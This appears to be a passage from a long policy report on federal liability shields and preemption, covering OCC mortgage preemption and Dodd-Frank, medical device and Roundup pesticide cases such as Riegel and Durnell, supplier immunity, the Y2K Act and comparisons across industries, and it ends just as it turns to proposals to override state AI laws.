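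This is a good argument against blaming the financial crisis on the 2004 rule, but a weaker defense of preemption in general. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, which both failed in 2008, were federal thrifts, savings institutions under a different federal agency that had exempted thrifts from state lending laws in 1996. The OCC copied much of its list from the thrift rule and cited the lack of complaints about that rule as evidence that preemption was safe.

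The rule could also have harmed many borrowers without explaining much of the national total. Suppose the exempt banks made a fifth of subprime loans and the rule raised the share of their loans that defaulted from 20% to 25%. The overall default rate would rise by only one percentage point. If competition from those banks also raised the default rate at all other lenders by one point, the overall increase would be 1.8 points, nearly half of it from lenders that the rule did not cover.

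### Dodd-Frank narrows the exemption

Congress reversed much of the OCC's policy in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. State consumer finance laws now apply to operating subsidiaries as they do to any other company, which ended the effect of *Watters*. Congress adopted the *Barnett* test of significant interference for the banks themselves. The OCC must decide preemption case by case, either for one state's law or for several with equivalent terms. It must support its findings with substantial evidence and consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act also created.

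Congress also added the specific federal rules that were missing in 2004. Mortgage lenders of every kind must now make a reasonable effort to check that a borrower can repay, and may charge prepayment penalties only on some safer loans. States may set stricter rules, though the *Barnett* test still limits which of them can apply to national banks.

The OCC narrowed its preemption rules less than the Act seemed to require. In 2011 it deleted the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept almost all of its list of preempted state laws, reasoning that the *Barnett* test led to the same results.

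### *Cantero* and the return of preemption

The question returned to the Supreme Court in a dispute over much smaller sums than those in predatory lending. Many banks require borrowers to pay money for property tax and insurance into an escrow account each month. New York makes lenders pay at least 2% interest on these accounts, so an average balance of $4,000 would earn the homeowner $80 a year. Bank of America paid Alex Cantero and other customers no interest, arguing that the National Bank Act preempted the state law.

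A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, reasoning that a state could not control the exercise of a national bank's powers, however slight the burden. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. It told courts to make "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" by comparing the state law with the laws in its earlier cases. The Court did not decide whether federal law preempted New York's law.

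Lower courts have since disagreed. Two appeals courts upheld similar state laws in 2025, but in May 2026 the court that had first heard Cantero's case ruled for the bank again. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026), issued later that month, declared that federal law preempts New York's law and thirteen others with equivalent terms. The OCC had changed its policy, having left such disputes to the courts for more than a decade, according to Mondaq's *OCC preemption decision and final rule regarding mortgage escrow account state laws*.

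At the same time, the OCC issued a second rule stating that escrow interest is a business decision for each bank. State laws that require interest conflict with that rule almost by definition. The OCC says it only wrote down a power banks had always had. But if courts accept this method, the OCC could preempt many other state laws by first declaring that banks have discretion over whatever the state regulates. The agency had proposed to preempt escrow laws that "eliminate" a bank's flexibility, but changed the word to "restrict" after industry comments.

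The OCC relied on no data, even though Dodd-Frank requires substantial evidence. It maintains that preemption is mainly a legal question, and the May ruling also held that courts need no proof of a state law's practical effects. One commenter submitted a case study from Iowa, which had repealed its own escrow interest law. The study found that lenders had recovered most of the interest through higher fees, which fell after the repeal. If that holds elsewhere, homeowners may lose little from the new rules. But that is a reason for other states to repeal their laws, and it does not show that the laws significantly interfere with banking.

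State officials objected much as they had in 2003. Cozen O'Connor's *States Oppose OCC Escrow Interest Preemption Proposals* (2026) reports that 23 attorneys general from both parties asked the OCC to withdraw its proposals. Ten states sued in federal court in Oregon in August, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sues to Block Trump Administration's Unlawful Handout* (2026). They argue that the OCC exceeded the limits in Dodd-Frank. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon, California, 8 other states sue Trump admin to protect interest payments* (2026) explains that they also object because state-chartered banks still have to pay the interest, which puts smaller banks at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court has asked for the administration's views on whether to hear the appeals court cases (Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

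The OCC's recent actions extend beyond escrow accounts. KPMG (2026) lists an interim rule and order from the agency on preemption and bank fees. The OCC has also asked California to exempt national banks from its climate disclosure rules and hinted that it might preempt them if the state refuses, according to Law360's *OCC Has 'Serious' Concerns On Calif. Climate-Disclosure Law*.

Dodd-Frank's rules on repayment and prepayment penalties remain in force, so a national bank could not return to the lending practices of 2005 even if the OCC wins. The limits on the OCC's power to override state laws are less secure. The consumer bureau, which was supposed to check that power, is also weaker than Congress intended, since the administration tried in 2025 to dismiss most of its staff.

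## Medical devices and pesticides: when federal approval blocks state lawsuits

The OCC overrode state lending laws with a rule that covered every national bank, but for medical devices and pesticides, a federal agency can displace state law by approving a single product. Congress barred states from adding to federal label requirements for pesticides in 1972, and to federal safety requirements for medical devices in 1976. Neither law mentions lawsuits, but the Supreme Court has held that a jury verdict can amount to a state requirement, since a company that keeps losing over its label or design will have to change it. An approval can therefore protect a manufacturer from lawsuits by people its product injures, and neither law created a fund to pay them.

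The U.S. Supreme Court has treated some approvals differently from others. Its latest decision on the subject, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), blocked a suit over the weedkiller Roundup. Earlier rulings depended heavily on what the agency had reviewed and what the manufacturer could change without permission.

| Decision | Product | What the agency had done | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker | Compared it with an older device | Suit allowed |
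| *Bates v. Dow* (2005) | Weedkiller that damaged crops | Approved the label without checking that the product worked | Suit allowed if state and federal standards matched |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Heart catheter | Reviewed it in full | Suit blocked |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Brand-name drug | Reviewed it in full, but let the maker add warnings | Suit allowed |
| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | Generic drug | Required the same label as the brand-name drug | Suit blocked |
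| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Weedkiller | Found that it needed no cancer warning | Suit blocked |

### The case for trusting the agency

A jury in a product case sees the person a device injured, but not the patients it saved. Suppose a heart device prevents 100 deaths a year and causes five. Each of the five families could bring a sympathetic case, and verdicts for all of them might drive the device off the market. An agency has scientists who can weigh the harm to some patients against the benefit to others. A single federal decision also spares the company from having to satisfy juries in different states that disagree about the same evidence.

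This fits Shavell's view that a shield reduces safety only a little where a competent regulator already requires what a court would. But that depends on the agency having examined the risk that caused the injury and being willing to reconsider its decision. The agency relies largely on the manufacturer's own data, and a clinical trial might follow patients for two years even though an implant may stay in the body for thirty.

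### Devices and the depth of review

The FDA requires a full review, called premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer must provide scientific evidence, including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices go through a shorter process, known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Galasso and Luo count 86,856 new applications for the shorter process from 1995 to 2020 and 888 for full review, so about one application in a hundred was for full review.

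Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the shorter process. Medtronic, the manufacturer, argued that the 1976 law blocked her suit because the law bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled for Lohr in 1996. The FDA had checked only that the pacemaker was equivalent to older models, so it had set no specific design requirement for a jury to contradict. The Court noted that the shorter review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full one.

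*Riegel* concerned a fully reviewed device. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery, after his doctor had inflated it beyond the limit on the label. The Court ruled 8 to 1 that full approval does create specific federal requirements, since the manufacturer may not change the design or label afterwards without permission. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she saw no sign that Congress had meant the 1976 law to take away patients' right to sue. Congress had passed the law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women.

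Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. This option is narrow, because an earlier ruling bars suits based only on a company's deception of the FDA. The 1994 aircraft law was more generous to plaintiffs, because it did not protect manufacturers that misled the regulator.

Full approval doesn't always involve much new evidence either. Manufacturers filed 38,289 supplements to approved applications from 1995 to 2020, more than forty for each original one. Many covered small changes. But in 2004 Medtronic used a supplement to win approval for Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, without testing the new wire in a clinical trial. The wires could fracture, and Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. A federal judge dismissed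 the patients' suits in 2009 because of *Riegel*. Medtronic settled the litigation for $268 million the next year, but the ruling had left the patients with much less bargaining power.

Democrats in Congress introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in 2008 and again in 2009 to restore the right to sue over fully reviewed devices. Neither bill reached a vote in either chamber.

### What changed after *Riegel*

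*Riegel* protected some devices and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups, which most federal shields don't allow. Galasso and Luo studied 45 device makers, comparing fully reviewed devices with devices from the shorter process that had generated unusually many injury and malfunction reports. Litigation over the fully reviewed devices fell significantly after 2008 relative to the others. The shield therefore gave manufacturers the protection they wanted, although lawyers looked for ways around it, such as alleging a manufacturing defect instead of a bad design.

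The ruling also changed how the remaining lawsuits affected new products. Before 2008, makers of fully reviewed devices introduced fewer new products in a category while defending lawsuits over it. This relationship disappeared after 2008. Galasso and Luo suggest that the surviving suits mostly concerned manufacturing defects, which give a company less reason to postpone a new design. A company facing a design claim may delay an improved model because the plaintiff's lawyers could use it as evidence against the old one, as Unison feared with its aircraft ignition systems.

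The slowdown was fairly contained even without the shield. Other companies in the same product category also introduced fewer products, but the effect on them was about half as large, and it did not spread to neighboring categories. Product introductions recovered about two years after the litigation ended, and patenting never slowed. These results offer little support for manufacturers' warnings that lawsuits discourage innovation across the whole industry.

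It is harder to say whether *Riegel* made devices less safe, because the comparison before and after the ruling measures lawsuits and new products, not injuries. The study separately finds that devices become safer after litigation, but this finding relies partly on the share of reports that involve injury or death, because nobody knows how often doctors used each device. If reports rise from 100 to 200 while injuries rise from 40 to 50, that share falls from 40% to 25% even though more people were hurt. Galasso and Luo acknowledge this problem and also use patents on safety features, which support the same finding.

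Their most striking evidence concerns reports that the FDA kept from the public. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers file summaries of injuries and malfunctions in a separate database, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Even a former head of the FDA had not heard of it. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the hidden ones did not. Plaintiffs' lawyers often find their cases in the regulator's own files, so courts are a weak backup when the regulator does not share what it knows.

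### Drugs and control of the label

The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as it does the riskiest devices, yet approval of a brand-name drug usually does not block a suit over its warnings. The federal drug law has no clause like the one for devices, so a manufacturer that wants to block a suit has to show that state law conflicts with a federal duty.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth. The label warned that the method of injection was dangerous but did not forbid it. A jury awarded her about $7 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Wyeth v. Levine* because FDA rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have given the warning state law required without violating federal law.

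A generic manufacturer cannot change its label on its own, because the label must match the brand-name label exactly. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court held that the company therefore could not add the warning that state law required. As Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recounted in *Durnell*, the company would have had to ask the FDA to ask the brand-name manufacturer to change the brand-name label. In 2013 the Court also blocked most design claims against generic manufacturers.

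Two patients can therefore take the same drug with the same inadequate warning, and only the one whose pharmacist dispensed the brand-name version can sue the manufacturer. The majority in *PLIVA* conceded that from the patients' point of view this "makes little sense". About nine in ten American prescriptions are now for generics. If the brand-name company stops selling a drug once cheaper copies arrive, the remaining manufacturers cannot change the label and have little legal reason to look for new dangers. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers add warnings themselves, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again. The industry objected, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

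### Why suppliers abandoned implants

None of these rulings addressed the companies that sell raw materials to device makers. Those companies had the strongest case for a shield, and Congress gave them one in 1998. DuPont had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each jaw implant made by Vitek, and had earned a few thousand dollars in all from the implants. After Vitek went bankrupt, Galasso and Luo report, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

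Suppliers normally raise their prices to cover a new risk, but DuPont could not easily do so. At five cents each, polymer for 50,000 implants brings in $2,500, so recovering $40 million from those sales would take a surcharge of $800 per implant, a figure DuPont could not have predicted. It also could not easily charge implant makers a special price, because they could buy the same polymer through wholesalers. It could have asked them to cover its legal costs, but a small company's promise is worth little if the company goes bankrupt, as Vitek had.

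DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey commissioned by the device industry, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most cited fear of lawsuits. Device companies began to stockpile materials and spend research money on finding substitutes.

The 36% fall in implant patenting affected companies of every size and both minor and important inventions. It was smallest for the six largest companies, which could offer suppliers better guarantees or buy materials abroad. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants fell by about half. Galasso and Luo also checked whether patients had become afraid of implants, but operations using them did not decline relative to other procedures. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, so leaving the market did the company almost no harm.

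Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year, using later estimates of what an additional device is worth to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. They call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't fully subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

### The 1998 shield for suppliers

Congress's first attempts to respond failed. Senators filibustered product liability bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed a broad one in 1996. Like the aircraft makers, the device industry succeeded after asking for narrower protection. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants, as long as they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material was not defective.

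The Act lets a supplier ask the court to dismiss the claims against it early in the case. DuPont kept winning because older legal doctrines already protected most suppliers, but defending itself was expensive, as it is for a small website facing a weak defamation suit. Suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and succeeded each time.

The implant maker remains liable, so the company that controls the design still has a reason to make it safe. The Act is hardest on patients whose implant maker has gone bankrupt, since they may lose the only defendant able to pay.

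Implant patenting recovered within about five years of the Act, and more strongly at American companies than at foreign ones, which suggests that the Act helped. But the difference between the years before and after 1998 is only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered them better insurance, which may explain some of the recovery. Patenting never rose above its old trend to make up for the shortfall, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost rather than delayed.

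This is still the best evidence from any of the seven cases that a shield can restore innovation. The evidence applies when a large supplier earns little from a risky market, its customers are too small to cover its losses, and nobody can estimate the risk well enough to price it. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics among the young fields where suppliers might react the same way.

### Roundup and the pesticide label

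The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve a pesticide's label before the product goes on sale, and federal law bars states from imposing label requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow*, Texas peanut farmers claimed that a weedkiller had stunted their crops in certain soils and that the label should have warned them. The EPA had approved the label without checking whether the product worked as advertised. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that such a suit could proceed if the state's standard matched the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include those without adequate warnings.

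The Roundup suits concerned health. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient, as a probable human carcinogen. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. They differ from the international agency partly because it considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators consider whether people's actual exposure is dangerous.

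More than 100,000 people claimed that Roundup had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Bayer, which bought Roundup's maker Monsanto in 2018, lost several early trials and agreed in 2020 to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. It later removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to home gardeners, saying it did so to reduce its legal risk and not because of safety concerns. The lawsuits changed the product, but whether they made gardeners safer depends on whether glyphosate was harmful and on the chemicals that replaced it.

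Bayer also asked legislatures for protection. In 2025 North Dakota and Georgia made an EPA-approved label a sufficient warning under state law, so juries there could not require further warnings. Georgia kept an exception for manufacturers that hide health risks from the EPA. Similar bills failed in several other states. In Congress, a 2023 bill would have given pesticide makers the same protection nationwide, and supporters later tried to attach it to larger bills. Durnell's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Congress was still debating this protection in the farm bill, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

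The dispute did not divide along party lines. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) notes that President Trump told the agriculture secretary in February to encourage glyphosate production, over objections from the Make America Healthy Again movement. The Court then gave Bayer most of what the company had sought from Congress.

### The ruling in *Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million in a suit over Roundup's lack of a cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment 7 to 2.

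Both sides agreed that a duty to warn under state law counts as a label requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that requiring a cancer warning would add to what federal law required. Before approving a label, the EPA has to decide that it contains every warning necessary to protect health, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the agency allows or orders a change. Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel*, because the device law has a nearly identical clause. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA reviews safety but had not reviewed whether Dow's product worked.

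Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the real federal requirement is the ban on selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, and that Missouri demanded nothing more. Under the pesticide law, approval is not a defense if a product turns out to be misbranded, and the device law has no such provision. In 1999, for example, the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't warn that the container could leak. It then fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded product.

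Kavanaugh replied that this provision covers only the EPA's own enforcement, and that the government had told the Court it does not pursue companies for using an approved label. The fine over the leaking container is hard to reconcile with that assurance. Kavanaugh's reading does have a practical advantage, because Jackson's would let juries in different states reach opposite conclusions about a cancer risk that the EPA had studied, despite a clause that Congress titled "Uniformity".

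The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added the warning itself. Jackson listed six occasions when the EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. The freedom to add a warning without prior approval allowed the lawsuit in *Wyeth* to proceed, but it could not do so in *Durnell* because the pesticide law blocks any additional state requirement, even one the manufacturer could easily meet.

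The majority named several substitutes for the lawsuits it blocked. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency to change a label and go to court if it refuses. These checks have some force, since a federal appeals court in 2022 set aside the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. But they don't compensate people who are already ill, and none of them gives an injured person access to the company's internal documents. States can also still ban a pesticide such as Roundup outright, but they can't require a cancer warning on it, much as they can refuse a nuclear plant but can't set its radiation standards.

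The decision may affect other industries, because federal laws on food and other consumer products contain similar clauses. In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas expects companies to cite *Durnell* wherever such a clause accompanies federal approval. If Congress included a similar clause in a law creating a new approval system, such as the proposed federal review of AI models, that law could block state lawsuits without mentioning them.

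### The remaining Roundup claims

*Durnell* blocks claims about the label, the basis of most Roundup suits. Plaintiffs have since tried other arguments. In September, lawyers for three cancer patients told a Missouri jury that Monsanto had not tested Roundup adequately, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026). The next month, Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026) reported that Bayer had defeated claims by three women in St. Louis.

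Bayer will still pay many other patients. On November 20 a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion, to be paid over two decades (Associated Press, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, 2026). It also covers people diagnosed in future years (Inquisitr, *Missouri judge approves Bayer's up to $7.25 billion Roundup settlement*, 2026). Bayer had announced the deal in February, four months before *Durnell*, when it could not be sure of winning. If the ruling had come first, the patients would probably have received much less.

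## What the earlier shields have in common and where they differ

The seven industries asked for protection in similar terms but received quite different laws. The table covers each industry's main shield. A "narrowing" is a new law or court ruling that opened the industry to claims it had previously escaped, or made claims against it easier to win.

| Case | Reason given | Form of shield | What stood in for lawsuits | Effect on supply or innovation | Effect on safety | Years to first narrowing |
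| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power (1957) | No insurer could cover a large accident | Cap on damages | Federal licensing, compulsory insurance, pooled payments | Not isolated; new orders stopped in the late 1970s | Not isolated; far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1980s and 1990s | 9 |
| Vaccines (1986) | Manufacturers were leaving the market | Near-immunity for design, with claims sent to a fund | Compensation fund, FDA | Lower prices and more clinical trials, but few new manufacturers | No sign of harm, but slow improvement | None in 40 |
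| Small aircraft (1994) | Lawsuits over old planes were stopping production of new ones | 18-year statute of repose | FAA, owners' own care | Shipments tripled by 2000, to 16% of their 1978 level | 11% to 14% fewer accidents per plane past the age limit | None in 32 |
| Online platforms (1996) | Sites that moderated became liable for what they missed | Immunity for users' posts | Nothing except pressure from users and advertisers | Not isolated | Not measured | 22 |
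| Firearms (2005) | City lawsuits could bankrupt the industry | Immunity with six exceptions | Dealer licensing, but no regulator of design | More handguns, according to one study | Not measured | 14 (in court) |
| Mortgages (2004) | Different rules in each state would reduce credit | Preemption of state lending laws | Federal bank supervision | About 11% more lending a year | More prepayment penalties and, less uniformly, more defaults | 5 (in court) |
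| Medical devices (1976) and pesticides (1972) | Experts should set one national standard | Preemption through federal approval | FDA and EPA | After 2008, lawsuits no longer slowed new fully reviewed devices | Not measured | 20 and 33 (both in court) |

Researchers had a good comparison group for safety in only two of these cases, aircraft and mortgages. Much of the other evidence is trends that could have several causes. Four generalizations fit most of the cases in the table, but some have much better support than others.

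### Shields revive supply when liability was what held it back

Whether liability was holding an industry back should be judged only on evidence from before the shield, because inferring it from the industry's later recovery is circular. That earlier evidence does point to liability for implant suppliers and vaccine makers. DuPont's legal costs far exceeded its earnings from implants, and liability made up most of the price of the DTP vaccine. Both markets improved after Congress acted, although vaccines became cheaper without attracting many new manufacturers.

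Liability was a smaller part of the aircraft makers' problem, and their sales recovered by much less than they had fallen. The cap on nuclear liability did not keep utilities ordering reactors.

Mortgages and handguns are exceptions. Neither industry had been shrinking much, yet national banks lent more after the OCC exempted them, and according to one study, the gun law increased handgun production. The extra lending led to more missed payments in the bust, so growth after a shield does not prove that the shield solved a problem. The platform shield cannot be used to test whether shields reverse a decline, because platforms had not been declining before it.

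Evidence across many industries suggests that liability does not usually hold back innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending in the early 1980s. Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low to moderate, but fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

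Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a survey of this research, use a simple model to explain why liability can push innovation either way. A product's expected profit is *b* − *rH*, where *b* is the profit before liability, *r* is the chance of an injury, and *H* is what an injury would cost the firm in claims. The gain from replacing an old product with a new one is therefore:

(*b*new − *b*old) + (*r*old − *r*new) × *H*

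Suppose the old product earns $10 million and has a 10% chance of injuring someone. The firm could replace it with a riskier product that earns $12 million and has a 15% chance, or with a safer one that earns $10 million and has a 5% chance. If an injury costs the firm $20 million, either replacement adds $1 million to its expected profit. At $60 million per injury, the safer product adds $3 million and the riskier one loses $1 million. Under full immunity, the riskier product adds $2 million and the safer one adds nothing.

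This calculation assumes the firm stays in the market. At $250 million per injury, even the safer product would lose $2.5 million, so the firm would do better to stop selling, as DuPont and two makers of the DTP vaccine did. That may be why research spending falls when liability costs are very high.

The correlation that Viscusi and Moore found could also arise partly because research leads to lawsuits. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and suspects that courts dislike unfamiliar products. Viscusi also draws a gloomier conclusion from the same results than Galasso and Luo do, stressing the harm at very high liability costs and doubting that consumers always value the extra safety enough to pay for it.

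A later study by Galasso and Luo gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it uses changes in state law. Between 1985 and 2005, many states capped the damages for pain and suffering that patients could win from doctors. Galasso and Luo found that a cap reduced medical device patenting by about 15%, probably because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits bought fewer devices that help prevent mistakes. The decline was largest in the fields of medicine where patients sue most often. Patents of the highest quality did not decline, so the loss to patients was probably smaller than one would expect from a 15% drop.

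These two studies measure the effect of the threat of liability. Actual lawsuits can have the opposite effect, since device makers introduced fewer products while they were defending lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found no significant difference in this decline between the cases that manufacturers won and the rest, so it seems to come more from the litigation itself than from the damages. This favors laws that let courts dismiss weak cases quickly, such as the 1998 law for implant suppliers, over laws that cap damages or block strong claims.

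The evidence for this generalization is moderate. It is best for the implant suppliers, whose withdrawal researchers could study with a comparison group.

### Safety holds up when something else supplies the pressure

The nuclear law covered both commercial reactors and weapons plants, which had very different safety records. Commercial reactors had an independent regulator and became more reliable. The weapons plants had no such regulator, and their neighbors' claims ended in large settlements. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that the regulator made the difference.

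Having a regulator does not always keep a shielded industry careful. National banks were still supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) when they became exempt from state lending laws, yet they made riskier loans. The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis wire without a clinical trial, and the health department neglected its duty to promote safer vaccines. These exceptions fit Shavell's reasoning, but it is hard to know in advance whether a regulator will demand as much as a court would. The OCC had assured critics that it was a tough regulator.

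The two best measurements found opposite effects. Aircraft owners who could no longer sue had fewer accidents, while borrowers who lost the protection of state law got riskier loans. This may be because pilots understand the danger and control much of it, whereas a low introductory rate can hide the danger of a mortgage. Potential victims' caution can replace lawsuits only if they are able to protect themselves. A bystander at a shooting usually can't, and neither could Matthew Herrick in the Grindr case.

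Some evidence suggests that limiting liability saves lives. According to Viscusi, the economists Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that state limits on tort claims prevented 24,000 accidental deaths, not counting motor vehicle deaths, between 1981 and 2000, or about 1,200 a year. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that more liability always means more safety. But those limits mostly reduced what plaintiffs could win and left negligence suits in place, so the result may not apply to an industry that nobody can sue.

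The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence on supply. For platforms and guns, the industries with no product-safety regulator, it comes mainly from individual cases.

### Lawsuits move to the edges of the text

Opponents have little chance of overturning a shield as unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (2010) concludes that Congress can generally limit or abolish state tort claims under its power over interstate commerce. It quotes the Supreme Court in the Duke Power case, which said that nobody has a "vested interest" in any rule of judge-made law. Lawyers therefore argue about what the shield's wording covers.

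All seven shields have led to arguments over what they cover. Courts have had to decide what counts as a "nuclear incident", whether a preservative is part of a vaccine, whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and which laws are "applicable" to gun sales. Plaintiffs also look for defendants the shields don't protect, such as aircraft repair shops. There is strong evidence that these disputes continue.

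Shields can reduce litigation as well as move it. One large aircraft maker had far fewer open lawsuits after the 1994 Act than in the early 1980s, and suits over fully reviewed medical devices fell after *Riegel*. No one knows how many people never sue because of a shield, so the total reduction could be much larger than the drop visible in court records.

The clearest exception is the 1998 law for implant suppliers, which has produced very few disputes. Courts can check fairly easily whether a supplier helped to design or make an implant, and patients still have another company to sue. The 18-year limit for aircraft is also hard to dispute, because it runs from the delivery date, which is a plain fact. Shields that depend on the meaning of a word such as "publisher" or "requirement" have produced longer disputes.

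Even a shield that eventually weakens can protect an industry for a long time. Section 230 was 25 years old when *Lemmon* was decided. The gun law was 14 years old when *Soto* was decided, though a few plaintiffs had gotten past it earlier.

### Shields gain exceptions but rarely disappear

None of the seven shields has disappeared completely. The mortgage rule came closest. Six years after the OCC adopted it, Congress ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and restricted the rest. Congress did so after a financial crisis, and it was changing an agency's rule, not a law it had passed. The OCC is now trying to expand the exemption again.

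The vaccine and aircraft shields are a different kind of exception to the pattern, since neither has been significantly narrowed. Both laws included concessions to victims from the start, which may have left opponents with less to demand later, but two cases are too few to be confident of this.

Shields can also get stronger over time. Courts greatly expanded protection for platforms in 1997, for fully reviewed medical devices in 2008, for vaccines in 2011 and for pesticides in 2026. When shields narrowed, courts often acted before Congress. They were the first to narrow the shields for guns, mortgages, medical devices and pesticides, while Congress was the first to do so for nuclear power and platforms.

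The evidence that full repeal is rare is fairly strong for these cases but weaker for shields in general, because a shield that Congress quickly repealed would probably not be famous enough to appear on a list like this.

The related claim that temporary shields tend to last has much less support because it rests on one example. Of the seven main shields, only the nuclear law had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it five times.

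### The Y2K Act as a check

The seven shields are well known partly because people kept disputing them. Less famous shields may have worked without much dispute, or may never have mattered. Grey mentions, for example, laws that protect blood banks from some claims, and laws in about half the states that stop people from suing restaurants for making them obese. The Y2K Act of 1999 is a useful check because Congress's auditors counted the lawsuits soon afterwards.

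Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1997 a Michigan grocery store sued the maker of its cash registers, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired after 1999. The case settled for $250,000. *Distributing Liability* (Mulvin, 2020), a history of the Act, counts at least sixteen such suits by September 1998. The consulting firm Gartner predicted that claims could reach $1 trillion, though its research director admitted that "nobody really knows". A U.S. Senate committee warned that lawsuits could overwhelm the courts and severely damage the economy.

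About ninety industry representatives joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in asking for protection. Trial lawyers objected that companies would have less reason to fix their software. President Clinton threatened a veto but signed the Y2K Act in July 1999. The Act gave companies 90 days to fix a problem before anyone could sue, restricted class actions, and moved many cases to federal court. It also capped punitive damages against small companies and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm.

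The expected surge in lawsuits over year 2000 problems did not happen. GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act (P.L. 106-37)* (2000) found 95 such suits, of which 42 were recent enough for the Act to apply. Parties invoked the Act in 18 of those 42. In 15 of the 18, the defendant invoked it first, usually to move the case to federal court or to challenge a class action.

Senator Patrick Leahy, who had requested the count, concluded that big companies had mostly used the law to delay relief for consumers. Harris Miller, who led a technology trade group, replied that the law had saved companies from a "legal firestorm" (IT World Canada). Miller could be partly right, because GAO could not count disputes that companies settled during the 90 days. But as of August 2000, GAO had found only one suit filed that year. The most likely reason is that programmers had fixed most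 of the important systems, so few customers had anything to sue over.

The Act partly fits the pattern. Its supporters relied on a forecast far larger than past claims justified, as supporters of the gun law later did. Companies also argued over its scope, and one court ruled that it did not cover a dispute between Xerox and an insurer. Its effect on repairs is unknown, but it probably had little time to discourage them, because Clinton signed it less than six months before the deadline.

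The Act differs most from the nuclear law in that it ended. It covered only failures before 2003, and by then the danger had passed, so companies had little reason to ask for more time. The nuclear law was supposed to last until experience had made private insurance sufficient, and nearly seventy years later the industry still says private insurance is not sufficient.

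## Proposals to override state AI laws and what the record predicts for them

Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. Most of these proposals target state regulation more than lawsuits. They differ mainly in what federal rules, if any, would replace the state ones. None had become law by early December 2026, and the three leading AI bills in Congress would now leave stronger state laws in force.

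### The ten-year moratorium

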